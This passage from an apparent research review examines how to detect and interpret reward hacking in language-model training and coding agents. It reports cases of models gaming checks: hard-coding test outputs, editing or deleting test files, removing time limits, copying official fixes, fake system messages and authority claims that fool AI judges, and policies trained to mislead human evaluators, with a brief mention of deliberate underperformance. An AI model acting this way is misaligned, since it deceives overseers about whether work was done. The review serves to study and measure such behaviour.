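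A strong penalty for change can also hold a policy in place. Many recipes subtract $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reward. For a single prompt, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If an exploit starts with probability $p_0$ and earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0, the exploit ends with probability

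$$p = \frac{p_0\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{1/\beta}}.$$

An exploit that starts in 0.1% of answers would grow to 96% of answers with a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, 13% with $\beta = 0.2$ and only 0.7% with $\beta = 0.5$, even though the judge is equally easy to fool in all three cases. The penalty would also hold back a correct method that started out equally rare, so a strong penalty can produce a weak policy that doesn't hack.

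When training keeps the policy close to its starting point, the result depends heavily on that starting point. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models on preference labels that sometimes favoured lies, and limited how far reinforcement learning could move them. They examined what predicted how often the final policy told lies that a lie detector missed. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, they could not distinguish the effect of the reward model's preference for such lies from the effect of how often the model told them before reinforcement learning.

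Groups of answers with equal rewards are another cause, because GRPO then gives every answer a weight of zero. If each of $g$ answers has an independent probability $p$ of earning the reward, the probability that the whole group gets the same reward is

$$p^g + (1-p)^g.$$

| Chance that one answer earns the reward | Groups of 8 with no learning signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
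| 50% | 1% |
| 95% | 66% |

A model that is too small for its task is in the top rows and learns from few of its attempts. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups carried no signal at the worst point of training, which left the policy "effectively frozen". Larger models have the problem too. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) sampled 800 groups of four answers to school math problems from a model with 9 billion parameters, and found that all four answers got the same reward in 69% of the groups. *ExTra* (2026) points out that if the recipe includes a KL penalty, only the penalty still acts on the policy in such groups.

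In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on math and found that the rewards were all equal in 28% to 45% of groups. Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, the share of such groups early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The usual loss and accuracy curves didn't reveal the problem, so researchers who report a weak policy should also report this share.

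These figures come from training with automatically checked answers. With a flawed judge, the policy also learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers if the judge rejects them all, but if the judge wrongly accepts one, that answer gets the largest possible weight. A lack of learning signal therefore prevents hacking only until the policy happens to write such an answer.

### Weak policies that still fooled their judges

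A policy can be too weak to make detectable progress on a task and still learn to exploit its judge. Wang found this with two Qwen2.5 policies, of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 2,000 worked solutions to school math problems, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Wang then trained each policy with GRPO on 5,473 other problems for at least 150 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The judge received the problem and the proposed solution, but not the reference answer, and marked the final answer as correct or incorrect.

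The 12 policy-judge pairs drew on two policies and eight judges. The table shows accuracy on the held-out problems and the share of the model's answers to them that the training judge accepted, both at the start and at step 150. The last row is the gold-reward control, in which the reward came from the reference answers.

| Training judge | 0.5B policy: accuracy | 0.5B policy: accepted | 1.5B policy: accuracy | 1.5B policy: accepted |
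|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | – | – |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | – | – |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | – | – |
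| Qwen3, 0.6B | – | – | 61% → 46.5% | not logged |
| None (reference answers) | 33% → 32% | – | 61% → 65% | – |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs where Wang logged it, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. The largest average gain in accuracy at any check was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error. Wang ran no equivalence test, and individual runs gained up to 8.5 points, so the data don't rule out small improvements.

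The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted about half of the wrong answers that the policies wrote late in training, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. Judges that were better before training at telling right answers from wrong ones were generally fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairs.

These exploits took little skill. The strongest Qwen judge accepted a solution in which the larger policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang had a language model classify 220 accepted answers that the automatic check had marked wrong, and it classified the first error in 127 of them as a wrong plan, such as a missing step. A weak solver already writes plenty of fluent wrong solutions before it is trained on the reward, and training only has to reinforce the ones that the judge accepts.

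### What the gold-reward control shows

Wang ran the gold-reward control with two random seeds per policy and measured accuracy on 500 held-out problems. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). The training recipe could therefore improve this policy's accuracy, and Wang attributes its flat accuracy under the AI judges to the judges' reward.

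In the control, the smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval of [−1.5, 5.9], so its flat accuracy under an AI judge is not evidence that the judge did any harm. But the control doesn't show that the smaller policy could not learn. One of its two runs gained 5.2 points and the other lost 0.8, and the width of the interval implies that a gain had to be about 5 points or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The intervals for the two policies also overlap widely, so it is uncertain whether the larger one learned more.

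The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% under the OLMo-2 judge with 1 billion parameters, but ended at 32% under gold reward. Since the recipe alone doesn't cause such a collapse, the judge's reward is the likely cause, even though the policy could barely learn with this recipe.

The smaller policy shows that a model that fails to learn a task can still hack its reward. In 150 steps, the share of its held-out answers that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell. A researcher who ran only the gold-reward control for the same number of steps might have concluded that this policy was too weak to learn anything.

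Accuracy on the training answers can also make a run look more successful than it was. It rose early in 11 of Wang's 12 pairs, by as much as 24 points. During training, the policy sampled each word from its probabilities, whereas the held-out test always took the most probable next word. Wang measured the larger policy both ways after 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Accuracy had risen by 23 points on sampled answers but by only 3.5 on the most probable answers, with an interval from −2.4 to 9.4. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured, so the early rise isn't a sign that it learned much math. It isn't a sign of hacking either, because the same thing happened under gold reward.

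### Did the policy ever produce an exploit?

A capable policy may fail to hack because it never happens to try anything that would work. Lyu and colleagues turned this into a number that researchers can compute before training. For each known trick, they estimate how often the starting policy produces it, $\hat{p}$, by sampling 4,000 answers. They estimate how often the judge accepts it, $\text{FPR}$ (the false-positive rate), by submitting it as the answer to 471 problems. With 256 answers per training step, the trick's exposure is

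$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR},$$

which is the number of times per step that the policy can expect a reward for the trick at the start of training.

The most direct test used policies fine-tuned on data with two tricks mixed in, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Each pair was chosen so that the trick with the higher exposure was the one the judge accepted less often or the one the policy produced less often. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

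| Trick | Share of answers | Accepted by judge | Exposure | First exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, step 60 |
| Claim of a proof, with no working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes, step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Claim of a proof, with no working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, step 60 |
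| Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The trick with the higher exposure won in all six runs. In the 12 main runs with exploitation, the first trick exploited always had the highest exposure, but it had the judge's highest acceptance rate in only six runs and was the policy's most frequent trick in only two. Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs after blocking one trick, and their recorded predictions of the winning trick were correct in three.

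Exposure also predicted fairly well whether any hacking would happen. Of the 21 main runs on hard problems with planted tricks, 13 had a trick with an exposure of at least 1.92, and 12 of those led to exploitation. None of the other eight did. This split is partly true by construction, because 1.92 is the lowest exposure at which exploitation occurred in these runs. In a fairer test, with three judges that weren't used to set that threshold, the threshold correctly predicted the outcome of eight of nine runs.

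The product of the two rates leaves out how much each reward is worth. On easy problems, tricks with exposures of up to 9.4 never took hold. The judges accepted 61% to 67% of all answers there, so an accepted trick hardly stood out from its group. On hard problems they accepted only 19% to 23%, and an accepted trick got about 2.6 times as much weight. If a share $q$ of the answers in a group of eight earns the reward, GRPO gives each of those answers a weight of

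$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

To spread, a trick also has to be accepted more often than the policy's other answers. In one of the runs with a blocked trick, the trick predicted to win was a fake system message that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers overall, so the fake message had almost no advantage and never spread.

By this reasoning, a policy's weakness can make hacking more likely. If most honest attempts fail, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group. This is an extrapolation, because Lyu and colleagues compared hard and easy problems for similar policies, not weak and strong policies on the same problems. The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources.

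### What a positive control can rule out

In Lyu and colleagues' positive control, the policy learned to leave out the usual boxed result after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. So if another run of the same length shows no exploitation, a broken setup is probably not the reason.

The positive control does not show that the policy would find a less obvious loophole. Most policies occasionally leave out a box by accident, but few would answer a math problem with a fake system message. A positive control is informative only about exploits that the policy is about as likely to find by chance as the planted one.

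Lyu and colleagues also used a judge that policies in earlier research had exploited. Policies with planted tricks exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The policy without planted tricks trained against the same judge, which was just as easy to fool, but it hardly ever tried, producing only 5 known tricks in 76,800 answers.

At that rate, a shorter run could easily contain no exploits at all. The rate is

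$$r = \frac{5}{76{,}800} \approx 0.000065,$$

so a run of 10,000 answers would contain 0.65 of them on average. If each answer is independent and the rate stays the same, the probability that the run contains none is

$$(1 - r)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.65} \approx 0.52.$$

A researcher who read every answer from such a run would have about a 52% chance of finding no exploits, even though the policy sometimes produces them. They would need about 46,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Because five is a small count, it is compatible with rates from roughly 0.00002 to 0.00015, at which the chance of a run with no exploits would range from 81% down to 22%.

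Even a run that contains a few exploits usually won't reinforce them. Lyu and colleagues fitted the step $t$ at which exploitation began to the exposure $x$ and found

$$\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln x.$$

For an exposure of 3.33, the formula gives step 82, and the actual figure was 60. Before any fine-tuning, the model had an exposure below 0.03, even if a judge accepted all its tricks. For that value the formula gives more than 10,000 steps, but the runs lasted only 300. The formula is probably unreliable so far from the data behind it, but it suggests that the absence of hacking in 300 steps is very weak evidence about a run of 30,000.

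All this evidence concerns one policy with 1.5 billion parameters and 14 known tricks. A larger policy might find a trick outside those 14, and then its exposure to the known ones would not matter.

### Models that can hack but rarely do

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports little success in producing hacking in more capable models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed checking program, and a secure program checked the same code for comparison. The problem descriptions contained hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

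The researchers trained mainly Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs gave the models a second attempt with feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between results on the flawed and secure checks grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Since the reward was rising, failed training probably doesn't explain why the models hacked so little. Even the small gap overstated the hacking, because some of it came from genuine but faulty solutions that passed incomplete tests.

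EleutherAI fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion) each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS used about 25% of them and Qwen3 used fewer than 5%. The two models had about the same skill but differed in how readily they used it without being asked.

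EleutherAI suspects that this difference explains the slow learning in the Qwen runs. If so, the absence of hacking in those runs is stronger evidence about Qwen3 than about the flawed checks. GPT-OSS might produce a different result on the same problems, and EleutherAI planned to continue with that model. The smallest model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, did lack skill. It failed to find many types of exploit, and its honest code often missed unusual cases.

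Beigi and colleagues also trained a Qwen model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and by the end of training about 65% of its answers were hacks, although its prompts never mentioned loopholes. EleutherAI's result therefore doesn't show that Qwen models are generally reluctant to hack. One possible reason for the difference is that Beigi and colleagues' three loopholes were part of the same testing program, so a trick that worked once could earn rewards on many problems. EleutherAI had about 29 problems per exploit on average, which gave each trick fewer chances to earn rewards.

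Asking a model to hack is an easy way to tell whether it lacks the skill or the inclination. If it finds no exploits when asked, the absence of hacking in training is weak evidence that stronger models won't hack. A model that finds them easily might start hacking after a change of prompt or a little fine-tuning. A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case neither its task score nor its failure to find exploits would show what it can do.

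### Does hacking start at a certain size?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in 2022 that hacking can appear abruptly as agents become more capable. They varied the agent's model size, its training time, the noise in its observations and how finely it could control its actions. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. At certain thresholds the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply. The behaviour of a weak agent just below such a threshold would not reveal what a slightly stronger one would do. Wang acknowledges that testing two policy sizes can't rule out such a threshold.

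Beigi and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding models. After the same amount of training on the same flawed tests, the share of hacks was 8% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families all ended between 45% and 50%. Someone who tested only the smallest model could have concluded that the tests were fairly safe to train on.

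Wang's policies thoroughly fooled their judges even though they were no larger than that smallest model, probably because the exploits required different skills. Beigi and colleagues' policy had to write code that interfered with the tests, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to whatever the test expects, whereas Wang's policies only had to write a convincing wrong solution. Whether a model is too small to hack therefore depends on the exploit.

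Hollinsworth and colleagues found another simple shortcut in a very small model. They asked GPT-4o to look for artificial patterns in their trained policies' answers. The Llama models showed mild patterns, mostly stock openings and closings. But the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately" and a phrase such as "I must inform you". Many of these answers were truthful, so the researchers suggest that the opening earned a high reward regardless of what followed. This kind of shortcut requires only the ability to repeat a phrase.

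Hacking does not disappear in larger models either. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained larger policies, undeserved credit grew about as fast as it had in the original policy. The larger policies reached similar training scores but did better with the held-out judges, so a researcher looking only at the held-out scores might have thought they exploited their training judge less.

*EvalSafetyGap* draws no general conclusion about the effect of model size from the published hacking rates of finished models, because the models also differ in training, prompting and design. It cites a test of tool use in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. It also asks researchers to report whether the model had a chance to inspect the tests or scoring code, and how many independent runs they made. If they don't report both,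 a low hacking rate could mean that the model had no opportunity to hack.

### Measuring the skill before the hacking starts

Beigi and colleagues tested for the skill directly. They collected hacks that pass the flawed tests but fail the complete ones, and showed the same hacks to the policy at many points in its training. For each hack, they asked the policy whether the code solved the task, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and what loophole would explain the difference. Two other language models graded the replies. The policy's recognition score is the share of hacks for which it clearly addressed all three questions.

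The recognition score passed 35% around step 124, about 40 steps before regular hacking began. Among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of their answers, those with a low score were still hacking in about 5% twenty steps later, while those with a high score had reached 37%. A policy that rarely hacks can therefore be about to start hacking regularly.

Recognising a loophole in someone else's code is easier than inventing one, and a model can infer from the questions that a loophole might exist. A high recognition score also doesn't guarantee a high rate of hacking. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had the highest recognition score, at 82%, but hacked in only 48% of its answers, a lower rate than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues think that its safety training partly suppressed the hacking.

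A further experiment shows that a policy can stop hacking without losing the skill. At about step 180, when 40% of the answers were hacks, Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests. The share of hacks fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the recognition score stayed at about 73%. After 80 steps they switched back to the flawed tests. Hacking returned to 25% of answers in 22 steps, whereas the original policy had needed 164 steps to reach that share.

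## Does failing a hidden check show exploitation or poor work?

Poor work can also be mistaken for hacking. Researchers often use hidden tests to look for reward hacking in coding agents. The agent sees some of the tests for a task and can run its program against them repeatedly. The researchers run the other tests after the agent has finished. The visible tests act as the training judge and the hidden tests as the held-out judge. If a program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the researchers suspect cheating.

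### Honest programs that fail hidden tests

Suppose an agent has to write a function that recognises leap years. The visible tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2028, and the hidden tests cover 1900 and 2032. A cheating agent could write a function that accepts 2024 and 2028 and rejects every other year. An honest but careless agent might accept every year divisible by four, forgetting that 1900 was not a leap year. Both functions pass all three visible tests and one of the two hidden ones, so their scores don't show which agent cheated.

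In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how often fixes pass one set of tests but fail hidden ones when cheating is impossible. For 449 reported problems in Python projects, one system wrote fixes and another wrote tests from the problem reports. The first system never saw those tests, so it could not have exploited them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 fixes passed the generated tests, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the projects' own hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 33.0% of the fixes that passed the generated tests failed the hidden ones.

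Ahmed and colleagues then showed the generated tests to the models and let them revise the fixes that had failed. Another 22 of Claude's fixes passed, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests, which raised the overall failure rate to 25.5%. The high failure rate among the revised fixes may be due to overfitting, but these were also problems Claude had already got wrong once.

One revised fix was for Django, a web framework that was displaying stored JSON data in Python's notation. The fix converted the data to JSON and showed a placeholder if the conversion failed. The generated test contained one simple value, which the fix handled correctly. The fix failed a hidden test, which contained data that cannot be converted and required it to appear in Python's notation, but nothing about the fix suggests cheating.

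These rates limit how much evidence of hacking a failed hidden test can provide. If every hack fails the hidden tests and 21.8% of honest programs also fail them, a hack is only 1 / 0.218, or about 4.6, times as likely to fail as an honest program. If 5% of the programs that pass the visible tests are hacks, a failed hidden test raises the probability of hacking to only 19%. EleutherAI's measure of hacking also flagged faulty but honest code.

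### Hidden tests compared with other methods

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared hidden tests with two other ways of detecting hacking. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and left the visible tests, and the script that ran them, in the agent's folder, so an agent could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. They hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The other two methods were checking whether the agent had changed the test files and having language models judge the finished code. A person reviewed the cases that these methods flagged as possible hacking.

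Gabor and colleagues put "heuristic" solutions in a separate category. These work for many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. One such solution tried every possibility for small inputs and returned 0 for large ones. They consider these solutions undesirable but not clear reward hacking.

The table pools results from three agents (Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro) on the 145 problems with sound tests. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and leave out five attempts in which Gemini solved the problem and then deleted the test files.

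| | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Reward hack | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Nine attempts passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test, and four of them were honest. Three used a method that was too slow, and the other missed an unusual case. Each of these four failed just one hidden test, so the number of failures may help to separate honest mistakes from hard-coded answers.

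Honest solutions that passed the visible tests failed a hidden one only 1.5% of the time, compared with five of the nine hacks and heuristics. That is a likelihood ratio of about 36 to 1, much higher than the 4.6 above, probably because the visible and hidden tests were random samples from the same set. Even so, almost half of the solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one were honest, because hacks and heuristics were so rare among the solutions that passed the visible tests. All these figures are rough because there were only nine hacks and heuristics.

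Hidden tests also missed some cases. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every test because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Gemini produced the only hack that passed every test. It had removed the time limit from the test script, but its solution turned out to be correct.

The language-model judges did better. On these problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and, as far as the researchers know, missed no hacks. But they only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged, so some hacks may have escaped notice. The researchers concluded that hidden tests added little to what the judges found.

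The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers. One asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but for one input the tests accepted only the pair (20250126, 1). An honest agent will almost certainly fail such a test and so look weak. The three agents hacked between 22% and 44% of these nine problems, compared with about 2% or less of the rest.

### Hacks that fail

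The right-hand column of the table matters most for the argument from a weak model. Claude hard-coded answers on three of the 145 problems, and at least two of those programs failed the visible tests because they hard-coded answers for only some of them. Anyone who looked for hacking only among programs that passed the visible tests would have missed the ones that failed.

Of the 159 attempts that failed a visible test, 27 (17%) were hacks or heuristics, compared with 1.5% of those that passed everything. A weak result was therefore mild evidence that the agent had taken a shortcut. But 26 of the 27 came from Claude, and most were heuristics that GPT-5 seems to have labelled without human review.

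Hacks often fail when a benchmark's designers have secured its grading. Agents submitted 132 deliberate bypasses in the long software tasks run by Desai and colleagues, and none earned a passing grade. *OWE-Bench* (2026), another test of long engineering tasks, reports attempted exploits in 38 of 2,912 trials. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. Eight of the 38 attempts earned some reward by other means, and the researchers set those scores to zero.

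Training can improve a policy's score without making hacking attempts more common. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent trained by reinforcement learning in five rounds. Its score on a standard set of programming problems rose from 49.1% to 61.5%, while the share of runs with an attempted hack stayed at or below 3%. The main text reports that none of these attempts affected the score, but an appendix describes a confirmed case in which the agent downloaded the official fix from GitHub, submitted the same change and passed. A reported rate of zero successful hacks therefore still needs to be checked against individual runs.

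A policy can also use an exploit on a problem that it solves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained policies in a setting where an answer could supply its own test function, which the grader would then run. They counted an answer as a hack only if it passed this weak check and failed the real tests. If a policy uses a working exploit in a share $u$ of its answers and correctly solves a share $s$ of the problems regardless, the measured hacking rate is

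$$u(1-s).$$

A policy that uses the exploit 95% of the time when it fails to solve a problem would have a measured exploit rate of 19% on problems it solves 80% of the time, and 57% on problems it solves 40% of the time. A weaker policy can therefore appear more prone to hacking only because it solves fewer problems.

### Do weaker models hack more?

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, report that weaker models do hack more. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests mostly checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined the same features. For a finished program $c$, they define the reward hacking gap as

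$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{visible}}(c) - s_{\text{hidden}}(c),$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but those with lower scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, did much worse on the hidden ones and so had larger gaps.

Part of that difference would appear without any hacking, because combining features is harder than building them separately. Suppose each of three features works on its own 97% of the time, and a hidden test needs all three features and all three connections between them to work. If a strong model gets each connection right 98% of the time, and everything is independent, it passes

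$$0.97^3 \times 0.98^3 \approx 86\%$$

of the hidden tests, a gap of 11 points. A weaker model that gets each connection right 90% of the time passes about 67%, a gap of 30 points. Both pass 97% of the visible tests, and neither has cheated.

Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most common failure, which they call feature isolation, was more frequent in weaker models. In a database task, for example, agents wrote separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows. Each part worked alone, but the grouping code could not use columns from a joined table. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers write that this is not deliberate reward hacking, although the program has a gap of 65 points on their measure.

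Other failures were real exploits. In one, Codex wrote a "compiler" that contained a table of the visible test programs and their correct outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever program did better on the visible tests, where the genuine compiler looked weaker than the exploit.

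One experiment helps separate a lack of skill from a lack of incentive. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, which gave agents a reason to make the features work together. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could do most of the work when the tests required it. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, probably because the agents found the combinations too difficult. The larger gaps of weaker models are therefore probably due more to lack of skill than to deliberate cheating, but the researchers didn't measure how much each contributes.

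Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, which its developers' tests had never checked. The researchers count this gap as reward hacking too, but by that standard almost any fault that a developer's tests miss would qualify.

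The measure has the opposite problem with very weak programs. Some agents produced compilers that didn't work at all. These compilers had a gap of zero, which the benchmark's definition treats as no hacking.

### An agent that does nothing

In *BAITBENCH*, a study by Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), one agent seemed to cheat less because it was inactive. The researchers asked agents to build models that predict values in a table, and planted a shortcut that worked on the public test but not on a hidden one. In one task, each row belonged to an entity, such as a user, and the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test. Genuine features accounted for about 40% of the variance in the values, the entity for another 40%, and noise for the rest.

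An honest model can't predict the entity's contribution for new entities, so its typical error is $\sqrt{0.4 + 0.2} \approx 0.77$ standard deviations on both tests. A model that averages the entity's four training rows has an error of only about $\sqrt{0.2 + 0.2/4} = 0.5$ on the public test. The hidden test contains new entities, which have no training rows to average, so this model can do no better than guess the overall mean, with an error of about 1.

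Two language models judged whether each run had hacked, with the hidden scores in front of them. Across seven agents, they classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Kimi K2.5 had by far the lowest rate, at 20.8%. However, 99 of its 178 runs had not logged a single experiment. Among the other 79 runs, the rate was 46.8%, and

$$\frac{79}{178} \times 46.8\% \approx 20.8\%,$$

so the inactive runs contributed essentially no hacks and more than halved the overall rate. Counted in the same way, the other agents' rates ranged from 50.0% to 76.5%. Kimi's was still the lowest, but no longer by much.

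The higher figure may not reflect what Kimi would have done if it had always been active, because the runs with logged experiments may have differed in other ways. For instance, Kimi never hacked on one of the three tasks, and it logged nothing in at least half of its runs on that task.

A follow-up experiment supports the inactivity explanation. Prasad and colleagues asked agents to state, for each experiment they logged, whether it was valid. Kimi logged experiments in all 17 runs with this instruction and hacked in 12 of them, compared with 5 of the 17 matching runs without it. The instruction was meant to discourage hacking but may have increased it by getting the agent to work. The researchers couldn't tell whether Kimi had been idle in the earlier runs or the company serving the model had returned empty or incomplete responses.

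The same could happen in training if many of a policy's answers were empty or cut off. Reporting the hacking rate both for all answers and for complete ones would reveal it.

### Comparing answers before and after training

EvilGenie, SpecBench and BaitBench evaluated finished agents that hadn't been trained against the tests used, so we can't use their hacking rates to estimate how often training against a flawed judge produces hacking. Failures are hard to interpret in trained policies too, because a policy can fail a held-out check by making an honest mistake, trying to hack and failing, or doing nothing. But researchers who train a policy can compare it with the model they started from.

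Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* with models that answer questions about images. The models had 2 to 32 billion parameters and were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. One reward was deliberately crude. For questions that were neither clearly harmless nor clearly dangerous, it gave 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering, before small adjustments for length and repetition. A much larger model that played no part in this training judged whether each answer was a hack, such as a needless refusal or a stock phrase.

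With the crude reward, the smallest model's answers to clear-cut questions were hacks 42.6% of the time after training. That rate alone doesn't show what training did, because the model might have refused too often from the start. Yao and colleagues therefore scored the answers from before and after training with the training reward, and kept only the questions on which the new answer scored higher. The share of hacks among those new answers is their newly rewarded failure rate:

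$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{new answer is a hack} \mid r(\text{new answer}) > r(\text{old answer})\big).$$

If gains in reward were unrelated to hacking, this rate would equal the overall hacking rate. It was higher for the smallest and largest models, under both the crude reward and a better one that also compared answers with a reference. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures.

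The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it never checks whether the old answer was also a hack. If a model replaces one needless refusal with another that scores slightly higher, the new refusal counts as newly rewarded although the failure is old. Judging both answers to every question would settle the matter. In an invented example with 100 questions, the result might be:

| | Hack after training | No hack after training |
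|---|---|---|
| Hack before training | 23 | 7 |
| No hack before training | 20 | 50 |

Here the hacking rate rose from 30% to 43%. Training created 20 failures and removed 7, a net increase of 13. The other 23 hacks were there before training.

Yao and colleagues had the large model score both answers to each question from 0 to 10, which shows more directly whether training made the answers worse. With the crude reward, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.98 points, and 54.9% of the largest model's answers got worse. With the better reward, the largest model's average rose by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of its answers still got worse. Some of the answers that got worse may not have been hacks.

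## How have researchers argued from weak models in print?

One published dispute is partly about whether a policy that never did better than guessing had hacked its reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF, a standard training method, made models more convincing but no more correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of that result to information missing from the training setup. They also described a run in which accuracy stayed near chance, and concluded that reward hacking had disappeared from it. Their case against the original setup is strong, but near-chance accuracy doesn't show that reward hacking had disappeared.

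### More convincing but no more correct

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training judge is usually a reward model. Wen and colleagues tested whether policies trained this way also learn to fool people. They used people as the held-out judge and reference answers or full sets of tests as the ground truth.

Some of the policies, based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the policy picked one of two possible answers and argued for it. The researchers tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on verdicts about such arguments and a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots. Another policy wrote programs and earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Afterwards, 35 people judged the arguments, with three minutes for each and access to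 the passage. Ten computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

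Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to a change in which questions it got wrong.

In one programming example, the initial and trained policies both wrote incorrect programs. The trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial policy's. But it passed every test the human evaluator wrote, so the trained policy looked stronger to the evaluator despite looking weaker by ground truth.

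Wen and colleagues expected a reward-hacking policy to improve significantly on the training reward but not on the true reward. By that standard, a policy can hack its reward without getting worse at the task.

### What the policy and its judge could not see

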